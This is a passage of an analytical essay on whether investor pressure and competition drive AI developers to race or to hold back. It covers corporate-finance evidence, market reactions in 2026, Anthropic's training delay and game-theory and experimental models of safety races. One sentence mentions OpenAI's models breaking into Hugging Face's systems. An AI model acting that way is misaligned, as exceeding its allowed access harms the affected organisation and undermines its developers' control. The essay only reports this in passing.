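Here r is the discount rate, α is the weight that investors give to the latest earnings, and π is the share of their own stock that managers will soon sell. The symbol π can also stand for the chance of a takeover or the company's need to raise money by issuing shares. The table shows h when r is 10 percent.

| π | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
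| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 16% | 27% | 51% |
| 10% | 22% | 47% | 96% |

If managers don't care about today's share price, they accept every project that returns more than 10 percent, as they should. If they plan to sell a tenth of their shares and investors give the latest earnings a weight of 0.2, they reject any project that returns less than 47 percent. Real companies don't demand returns that high, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

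Stein's model applies only to spending that investors can't see. A new factory appears in the accounts, so managers can't mislead investors by cancelling it. An AI developer's data centres are also visible, but its safety work is mostly hidden. Investors can't easily tell whether staff tested an AI model for four weeks or ten, so managers have a reason to skimp on testing but not on data centres. If a chief executive publicly announces a delay for safety work, investors know why sales will be late, so in Stein's model he has much less reason to avoid the delay.

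Earnings also matter less at young companies, because this year's figure reveals little about a product that doesn't exist yet. Stein repeats a joke among analysts of high-tech startups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." But investors in these companies watch other numbers. Aghion and Stein (2008) study firms that must choose between growth and profit margins, and point out that investors shift their emphasis between the two. If investors in AI developers mostly watch revenue growth, managers may be tempted to inflate revenue instead of earnings, for example by releasing a model before it is ready.

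### What financial executives said they would do

Some of the best evidence that managers behave this way comes from managers themselves. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed 20. They emailed the survey to members of a professional organisation and handed out paper copies at a New York conference in November 2003. About one in ten of those they approached responded.

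Eighty percent of the executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance if their company was about to miss its quarterly earnings target. To meet the target, 55 percent would delay a new project, even if this sacrificed a little value. In answer to a separate question, 78 percent said they would give up some economic value to keep earnings steady.

Another question described a project that returned 16 percent at a company whose capital cost 12 percent, so the project was clearly worth doing. On average, executives put the chance that the company would go ahead at 80 percent if it would still meet analysts' forecasts exactly, but at 59 percent if the project would leave earnings 10 cents a share short. One executive explained why small misses matter so much by saying, "if you see one cockroach, you immediately assume that there are hundreds". Investors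 expect a healthy company to find a few extra cents somewhere, so they take a miss as a sign of worse problems.

Technology companies were more willing than others to make these sacrifices: 90 percent would cut discretionary spending and 72 percent would delay a project, compared with 79 and 53 percent elsewhere. Staying off the stock market doesn't necessarily free a company from the pressure to meet a target. The private companies in the survey were no less willing than the listed ones to cut spending. Of the private companies, 86 percent would do so, though there were only 46 of them, so the difference from the listed companies could be chance.

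The executives were answering hypothetical questions, and those who replied may not be typical. But executives have little reason to admit to wasting shareholders' money if they don't do it. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, the same researchers wrote that companies lost more value by striving for earnings targets than investors had lost in the high-profile frauds of the time. Most of the executives had only small or moderate sacrifices in mind, however, so the survey doesn't show that they would take a serious risk with the company's future.

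The survey suggests that pressure over quarterly earnings would, if anything, favour restraint in training AI models. Training a model costs money now and earns nothing until later, so a manager who wants to improve this quarter's earnings can postpone a training run, just as the executives surveyed would postpone a project. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent four times as much on computing for research and future models as on serving its customers, though fixed contracts limit how much of this a developer could save. The same pressure would discourage a developer from delaying the release of a finished model, because it has already paid for the training and needs the sales.

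### Kaplan and the long-run record

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that short-termism does much damage. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), he points out that critics have accused American companies of it since around 1980. If companies had neglected the future for that long, their profits should have fallen by the time he wrote, but profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy.

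Kaplan also argues that if listed companies were turning down good long-term projects, venture funds could have financed those projects and made unusually high returns. The funds did very well in the 1990s, but since then their average returns have roughly matched the stock market's. Investors have also paid high prices for companies with little or no profit, which makes sense only if they care about earnings many years away.

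A company can invest for the long term even if its shareholders are impatient. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can profit from a factory's modernisation before the factory pays off, because the share price rises as soon as other investors recognise the plan's value. The paper also warns that trading unrelated to a company's prospects makes share prices more volatile and can make capital more expensive.

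Kaplan's evidence counts strongly against the claim that short-termism has badly damaged American business. It is weaker against the claim that managers waste a few percent of their companies' value, because profits can rise for other reasons, such as weaker competition, and hide the loss. The executives' answers and Kaplan's figures can therefore both be right.

Neither settles whether the stock market discourages restraint in AI. Shareholders, like private investors, bear only a small part of the harm from an accident, so even those with perfect foresight might approve of skipping a safety test. Listed developers could therefore be too careless even if Kaplan is completely right about short-termism.

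### Alphabet and the Bard demonstration

The best-known case of investors punishing an AI developer took place in February 2023. Google had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 but had mostly kept it from the public, partly because it worried about false or offensive answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the next month Google's managers told staff that the company had to be more careful than a startup because people trusted its answers.

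On February 6, 2023, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, and published an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. On February 7, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Reuters pointed out Bard's mistake on February 8, the same day Google held an event in Paris that investors found lacking in detail. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7 percent that day, erasing about $100 billion of market value, and fell another 4 percent the next day.

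An error about a telescope can't by itself explain Alphabet's $100 billion loss in market value. Investors may have taken the error as evidence that Google was behind, in which case they were punishing the company for its earlier hesitation. They may also have been punishing it for haste, if they concluded that it had released a product before it was ready, as some of its own employees complained. Google had hurried because a rival had moved first. The fall in the share price fits both explanations, and both are probably partly true.

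Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, no rival offered the public anything as good, and there is little sign that investors minded Google's restraint. That fits the view that a developer can hold back with little harm to its share price as long as others do too. Alphabet's shares fell after Google demonstrated Bard in February 2023, but by mid-May, after Google had shown a range of new AI products, they were worth more than before the demonstration. Google did not return to its earlier caution, though. It opened Bard to the public in March and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. ChatGPT's success would probably have pushed it to do this even if its shares had never fallen.

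### Spending that investors accept

Investors have since financed some of the largest long-term projects in the history of business. For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on data centres and other lasting assets, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The four had spent about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the boom had pushed free cash flow, the money a company has left after paying for its running costs and investments, below zero at Alphabet and Meta.

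If investors cared only about the next quarter's earnings, they would not tolerate this spending. Stein's model helps to explain why they do, since data centres are an investment that everyone can see. But shareholders accept the cost because they expect it to keep these companies at or near the front. Nothing about the boom suggests that investors who are patient about profits would be equally patient with a company that let its rivals get ahead.

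Investors tolerate heavy spending only up to a point. In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by almost a quarter in a day after it reported lower profits and forecast higher costs while spending heavily on virtual reality. The following February, it lowered its spending plans and announced a large share buyback, and the shares rose 23 percent. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so shareholders could not have forced him to cut back, but they could sell their shares. Some investors might welcome an AI slowdown if it saved enough money.

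### September 14

Monday, September 14, 2026, was the first trading day after the heads of the leading American AI developers endorsed a slowdown. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 1 percent that day, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that share prices that morning differed sharply between companies that sell chips and companies that buy them.

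| Company or index | Change on the morning of September 14 |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Down almost 6% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | Down 5% to 6% |
| Nvidia | Down more than 3% |
| Amazon | Down about 1.6% |
| Meta | Up about 1.4% |
| Microsoft | Up 1.6% |
| Alphabet | Up almost 2% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained that cloud companies must keep building data centres if AI keeps improving quickly, but can stop and "just digest what they have" if progress slows. Suppose a cloud company has $150 billion a year left after its running costs and spends $140 billion on construction and chips, leaving $10 billion. If it cuts this investment by a quarter, it has $45 billion left, and its existing data centres keep earning money. Its chip supplier loses a quarter of its orders from that company. Luria compared such a cutback to Amazon's decision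 to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which caused its cash flow to surge.

Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. He also noted that China was not slowing down. The Chinese developer Z.ai had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Both explanations could account for Meta's rise, but they have opposite implications for restraint. If Luria is right, investors in the big cloud companies would welcome an industry-wide slowdown. If Ives is right, they expect any company that slows down to lose ground, and were buying shares in the companies that would benefit. Luria's explanation fits the other gains better. Alphabet owns one of the laboratories whose leaders had just supported a slowdown, and Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI, so neither would obviously benefit if OpenAI and Google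 fell behind.

The share prices are weaker evidence of how much a real slowdown would reduce chipmakers' value. A share price moves by roughly the change in an event's probability multiplied by the effect the event would have. If the weekend's statements made investors think a slowdown was 10 percentage points more likely, a 6 percent fall implies that a slowdown would cut chipmakers' value by 60 percent. If they thought it was 30 points more likely, the implied cut is only 20 percent. Roytburg quotes Luria, who doubted that the slowdown was real because no laboratory had announced a halt to training.

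Other news could have moved prices that day. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel after the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, stepped up their attacks. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5 percent, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. High interest rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, so they may explain some of the fall in chip shares, but not why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose.

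So investors did not treat a slowdown as bad for every AI company. But they were reacting to the prospect that all the leading developers would slow down, which would leave those developers in the same order. The reaction on September 14 therefore doesn't show how investors would treat a listed company that slowed down alone.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's listing on November 19 made such a test possible. The company told buyers before the sale that profit would not always come first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) notes that the prospectus identified Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, with the wider duties that status brings.

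Because of this warning, a shareholder who lost money on a delayed model would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility. The warning may also have discouraged some investors who would object to a delay from buying shares. But investors can't tell from a duty to balance safety against revenue how much revenue the company will give up, since the duty is consistent with a delay of two weeks or two years. In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that it had to expand revenue rapidly to pay for its computing. Someone who bought the shares at $83 could reasonably have expected a cautious company, a fast-growing one, or both.

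Anthropic is well protected from one source of pressure Stein describes, because the founders' voting power and the Long-Term Benefit Trust make a hostile takeover almost impossible. But it is exposed to another, because its managers still have reasons to care about the share price. The company may need to sell more shares to meet its computing commitments, and it pays its staff partly in stock. Its first full quarter as a listed company won't end until March 2027, so there is no record yet of how it behaves when it is about to miss a forecast.

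### November 30

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), put them at $98.85 in early trading, up about 8 percent. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported a gain of roughly 7 percent when the market opened. EconoTimes gave a closing price of $102.32, up 11.4 percent, but published it at 1:27 p.m. in New York, more than two hours before trading ended, so the Reuters figure is safer to use.

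This is evidence against the claim that the stock market will punish any developer that delays a model for safety. If most investors had believed that, the shares would probably have fallen, at least at first. It is much weaker evidence that investors liked the delay.

One reason is that other technology shares rose on the same day. At midday, according to Associated Press figures that EconoTimes cites, Anthropic was up 9.9 percent, the memory chip maker Micron 7.3 percent and the chip company Broadcom 4.9 percent. To measure the effect of news, analysts estimate how much a share would normally have moved with the market, subtract that from the actual change, and attribute the rest to the news. By this method, the news added 5 points if Anthropic normally moves as much as Broadcom, but took away about 1 point if it normally moves one and a half times as much as Micron. Analysts usually need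 months of prices to choose between such estimates, but Anthropic had been trading for only six days.

Its share price had also been unstable during those six days. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and dipped below $83 the following week. The Reuters figures imply that they were back at about $92 before Amodei published his essay. They had just recovered by more than 8 percent without any announcement about training, so a rise of that size was not unusual.

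In his essay, Amodei also proposed federal legislation and said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which might reassure customers. He ruled out anything more drastic, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his view that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Over the weekend, according to Nolan, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them and some experts thought they were overblown, but investors who believed them might have bought the shares for that reason alone.

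The direct cost of the delay was in any case too small to show up in the share price. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year, so losing all of it for six weeks would have cost less than $8 billion. That was under half a percent of the company's value, which was roughly $1.8 trillion at that morning's price, and the share price had just moved by 8 percent. Investors would have sold heavily only if they thought a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose its leading position.

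The rise also doesn't show that listed developers delay as often as they should. One study found that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments, which the economist Michael Jensen took as a sign that managers who care about share prices don't underinvest. Stein replied that if managers approve only exceptionally good projects, investors will be pleased with each one, even if managers reject others that are merely good. In the same way, if managers announce only delays that they expect investors to accept, the shares will rarely fall on the news, and these price reactions won't reflect the delays that managers rejected because they feared the market's response.

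Reuters saw a sign of investor pressure in another part of the announcement. Anthropic will now wait before using a frontier model to help build the next one, but for much less time than Amodei wants the law to require. Investors may be part of the reason, but so may competitors, who would not have to wait at all.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI decided not to go public yet. Altman called 2026 an ill-advised time to do so and gave the company's safety work as the reason. In an interview with Fortune that September, he also said that safety standards were "not at a place" to push AI capabilities much further, according to Roytburg. A company that expects to slow its research has a reason to stay private, because it won't have to defend quarterly results to the public.

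But the earlier report that OpenAI might wait because of its valuation came out a month before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the break-in can't be why the company first considered waiting, though it may have led to the final decision. Both reasons could hold, and a chief executive would naturally prefer to talk about safety. The weak demand from private investors that autumn further supports the financial reason.

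Staying private also protects OpenAI less than it may seem to. In Stein's model, managers cut corners when they need a high share price soon, and a company about to sell new shares needs one whether the sale is on an exchange or in a private round. OpenAI was planning both kinds of sale within months, so it had more reason to impress investors than a listed company with enough cash to wait.

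## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Investors can raise the reward for racing, but a developer's best choice also depends on what it could lose. People who claim that no developer can slow down are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If a developer would do better to hold back whenever its rival does, the race is an assurance game, and a credible promise to hold back may be enough to end it.

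### When racing stops paying

Suppose two equally capable developers, A and B, must each race or hold back. Five quantities determine what A should do:

- V is the prize, meaning the profit and power that go only to the winner.
- b is the shared benefit that each developer gets from safe AI, whoever builds it.
- r is the risk of a catastrophe if one developer races.
- R is the risk if both race.
- L is the loss that a catastrophe would cause A, on top of the gains it would miss.

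Assume that holding back adds no risk, that developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win, and that a developer racing alone always wins.

If B holds back, A gets V/2 + b by holding back too and (1 − r)(V + b) − rL by racing. A should therefore hold back if

r(V + b + L) > V/2.

The left side is what A expects to lose from the added risk, and the right side is the half of the prize that A gains by making sure it wins.

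If B races, A gets (1 − r)b − rL by holding back and (1 − R)(V/2 + b) − RL by racing. It should hold back if

(R − r)(b + L) > (1 − R)V/2.

This condition is usually harder to meet, because A can now prevent only the extra risk that it would add to B's.

Suppose the prize is 100, the shared benefit is 50, and the risk is 10 percent if one developer races and 15 percent if both do. With a loss of 50, the left side of the first condition is 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is less than the 50 on the right side, so A should race. With a loss of 500, the left side is 0.1 × 650 = 65, which is more than 50, so A should hold back if B does. The table shows what A gets in each case.

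| Loss from a catastrophe | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 130 | 40 | 77.5 | Race, whatever B does |
| 500 | 100 | 85 | −5 | 10 | Do the same as B |
| 1,000 | 100 | 35 | −55 | −65 | Hold back, whatever B does |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the loss is below 350 and an assurance game if it is between 350 and 800. If the loss is above 800, A does better by holding back even if B races.

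Bankruptcy is unlikely to cost a company several times what the prize is worth, so developers are probably in a prisoner's dilemma over accidents that would at worst bankrupt them. But executives could easily count a catastrophe that they would not survive, or would hate to inflict on others, as a loss of more than 350. The impossibility claim is therefore weakest for the worst disasters, provided that executives believe such disasters could happen.

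One confident rival is enough to prevent mutual restraint. Suppose the loss is 500 and B thinks that racing alone carries a risk of only 2 percent. B would hold back only if the loss reached 2,350, so it races. A still puts the risk at 10 percent and would have held back against a cautious rival, but it now does better by racing too. Evidence about the danger may therefore matter as much as trust.

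The result also depends heavily on how much speed helps. If racing against a cautious rival raised A's chance of winning from 50 percent to only 60 percent, the first condition would become r(0.6V + b + L) > 0.1V. With the same prize, benefit and risk, A would then hold back even if L were zero.

### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, list five things that make it easier for developers to cooperate: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little exposure if a rival cheats, little advantage from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Apart from trust, each corresponds to one of the four payoffs in a row of the table.

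Changing one payoff can reduce how much developers need to trust each other. In the middle row, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Suppose a government promises A a grant worth 10 if it holds back while B races, so that A gets 5 instead of −5. The threshold then falls to 25 percent, and if B does hold back, the government pays nothing.

Askell and colleagues call the race a collective action problem, but they define the term more loosely than usual. The philosopher Jon Elster's definition requires that each party gain by defecting whatever the others do, while theirs requires only that each party gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Their definition therefore covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, although trust is a remedy only in the stag hunt.

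They also argue that drug companies, which also gain by being early to market, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make selling unsafe products expensive. These pressures raise L in the formula. The same pressures were weaker for AI in 2019, because customers could not judge how safe a model was, developers often could not measure it either, and much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Sudden progress would weaken them further, since a company might gain a huge advantage before courts or customers could react.

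Askell and colleagues admit that being first may not be worth much. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead, and a company with a large lead has less reason to cut corners. Either possibility would reduce V and therefore the temptation to race.

### When regulation helps

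*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies which choices spread when developers copy whoever is doing best. In its model, 100 developers repeatedly compete in pairs. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of losing everything. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

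In a short race, the final prize is so large that nothing earned along the way matters much. Counting the prize as 1 and adjusting for the time it takes to win, two safe developers get 1/2 each, while two unsafe ones get s(1 − p)/2 each. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one gets s(1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing. Developers are therefore better off if everyone is safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

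But safe behaviour tends to spread through the population only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, developers gain more from speed than they lose in accidents, so a rule that made them all safe would leave them worse off. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour spreads although everyone would prefer safety, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, safety spreads without regulation.

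In the middle range, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 33 and 67 percent and an assurance game when p is higher. The boundary is 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one gets more than 1/2 only when p is below it. When p is 70 percent, a developer should choose safety only if it is at least 82 percent sure that its rival will do the same, which is why unsafe behaviour still spreads. When p is 90 percent, it needs to be only 18 percent sure. So developers won't necessarily hold back even if the race is an assurance game.

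Copying a rival's last move doesn't protect safe developers in a short race. By the time they respond, the unsafe developer is already ahead and goes on to win the prize. Adding competitors widens the range in which regulation helps, because it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, and safe developers usually do well without regulation. When the risk is fairly low, they may even be too careful, and Han and colleagues find that encouraging risk would then raise average payoffs. Frontier AI development has features of both long and short races. Developers already earn billions from existing models, as in a long race, but a developer that expects recursive self-improvement to produce a winner soon will behave as if the race were short.

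The advice not to regulate below 33 percent applies only to developers' interests, because the model measures welfare as the average payoff among developers. A company might reasonably accept a 30 percent chance of going bankrupt in return for finishing much sooner, but its neighbours wouldn't accept a 30 percent chance of dying so that it could.

### Countries and a moratorium

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between countries is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as the claim that racing makes great power war and loss of control so likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. But restraint is not the only sound strategy in a trust dilemma, because mutual racing is also stable.

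The danger of war makes the assurance game more plausible, because it adds to the risk of racing even if the technology itself is safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country might attack if it feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also give reasons to doubt that it would, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China would each hesitate to bomb the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons. But leaders who don't believe in superintelligence also have little reason to fear losing control of it, so their disbelief makes both war and restraint less likely.

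Roussel and colleagues calculate when self-interest would lead two countries to stop developing superintelligence. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and −C if there is a catastrophe. Four variables determine its choice:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 if the loser benefits just as much to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
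- technological uncertainty, σ

A country that pauses can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. A country that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

For two equally capable countries, write k for 0.15/σ. Pausing is then the best reply to a pause if

C > W(1 − e^−k)/0.3 − 1,

and the best reply to a race if

C > 0.85W(e^k − 1)/0.3 − 1.

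The table applies these formulas to the three combinations of values that Roussel and colleagues illustrate.

| | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even if the rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefit, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

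The race is an assurance game for values between the two numbers in each row. In the first row, a country that thought losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good should pause if it trusted its rival to pause, and race if it didn't.

Higher uncertainty (σ) favours a pause because racing then improves a country's chances of winning by less, so the country has less reason to take the risk. This differs slightly from the reason Roussel and colleagues give. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the countries always wins, and a larger σ only makes it harder to predict which.

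A large capability gap creates a different problem, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader still wins 62 percent of the time, so it does better to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Trust wouldn't help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped. It would pause if something made racing less attractive, such as a share of the benefits or a penalty, or if it came to believe that C was above about 3.6.

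Roussel and colleagues believe that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. But C is measured relative to the prize, and the amounts investors pay for AI companies suggest that many people now expect a bigger prize too. If the fear and the expected prize have grown in proportion, the case for pausing is no stronger. Also, the fears that matter are those of the people who decide, and in September 2026 Trump dismissed even a slowdown. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though this doesn't affect the algebra.

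In the model, countries can only race or stop. Roussel and colleagues suggest that a middle option, in which a country keeps developing AI but spends more on safety, might be best in a narrow range of circumstances. That option would be close to pacing, but they leave it for later research.

### An experiment with people

People don't always follow game theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play companies in a technological race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent were from South Africa. Participants earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

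The game worked like this:

1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
2. Each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. A hundred points were worth £2.
3. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ended with a probability of 20 percent, so it lasted nine rounds on average.
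4. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points. If they were level, they got 50 each.
5. The winner might then lose everything earned in the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who tied ran the same risk, but a player who lost the race did not.

In the 60 percent group, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

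A single round isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Over the whole race, the type of game depends on the maximum risk. The table shows the average points for a player who makes the same choice in every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Actual Unsafe choices |
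|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

For players who stick to one choice, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between 13 and 51 percent, and none of the three groups faced a maximum risk in that range. At 60 and 90 percent, the race was an assurance game. At 90 percent, Safe was the better choice for anyone who thought the other player had more than a 3 percent chance of also sticking to Safe. Participants in that group still chose Unsafe more than half the time, and a winner who did so at the group's average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

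One reason may be that players could cheat a little. Someone who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, this carried only a 10 percent risk and was worth about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that once such strategies are possible, two players who always choose Safe are not in equilibrium in any of the groups. An agreement between real developers would face the same difficulty if a tiny lead brought a huge reward, because inspectors would have to catch even small breaches.

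The researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect their choices, and that prediction failed too. They added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and people in it chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

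They then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. In a simple version of their analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, it fits many earlier experiments in which people repaid cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating.

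### Did falling behind make people reckless?

Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In their most detailed analysis, if both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. A developer that fell behind might similarly start cutting corners to catch up, even if it had been careful until then.

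This is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is fragile. Its p-value was 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05, and rose to 0.113 when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. In simpler analyses, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The finding also came from a search for patterns after the planned tests had failed, which makes a chance result more likely.

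The simpler analyses might hide a real effect of falling behind. Choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so the players in front tend to be the ones who like choosing it. Adjusting for first-round choices partly corrects for this, and the effect was clearer after that adjustment. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start could settle the matter.

The experiment also doesn't show that competition itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. To test that, researchers would need to compare the participants with people who developed the technology alone.

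Real developers could be more cautious than the participants or less. The participants were playing for a few pounds, and an accident hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An executive whose decisions might kill strangers has a moral reason for caution that the game left out. But the participants had no investors demanding growth and no staff who might leave for a rival, and those pressures could lead a developer to take more risks. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

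Players could see each other's past choices, but they couldn't talk, make promises or agree to penalties, which are the tools most likely to work in an assurance game. The high rate of Unsafe choices at 60 and 90 percent is therefore evidence of how people behave without those tools, and it doesn't count against the view that developers who could negotiate would hold back together.

### The same race with language models

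In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reports a version of the experiment with AI models as players. They compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
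| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but the rival's previous move was among the weakest predictors of its choices, while it was by far the best predictor of people's. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people in how much it responded to its rival, although it chose Unsafe far less often than they did. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the maximum risk.

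Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was lowest and almost never when it was high. If players stick to one choice, this is roughly the best strategy under the payoff table for anyone who expects the rival to reason the same way. People's choices barely changed between the 60 and 90 percent groups.

People also varied much more than any single model. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human participants. Every race that Claude Opus 5 played fell into two of them, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A simulated industry in which one model plays every company would therefore miss the variety that makes a real race hard to predict, including the one reckless company that can force the others to speed up.

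In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which resembles the human result. But when it was told to act like someone who enjoys risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. Telling a model to act like the boldest character rather than the most cautious raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's attitudes to risk made almost no difference to how they played.

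The models may not all have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They didn't give this test to the seven models they compared with people. Those models may well have done better, but without the test it is unclear how much their choices reflect strategy rather than the wording of the instructions.

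## What AI developers have done when restraint was costly

The people in these experiments lost a few pounds at most by playing safe. A real developer that holds back can lose customers and staff and fall behind its competitors, yet several developers have withheld a model, limited who could use it or delayed training the next one. How much we can conclude from these decisions depends on what each developer gave up, how long it held back and why it stopped holding back.

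### Early cases

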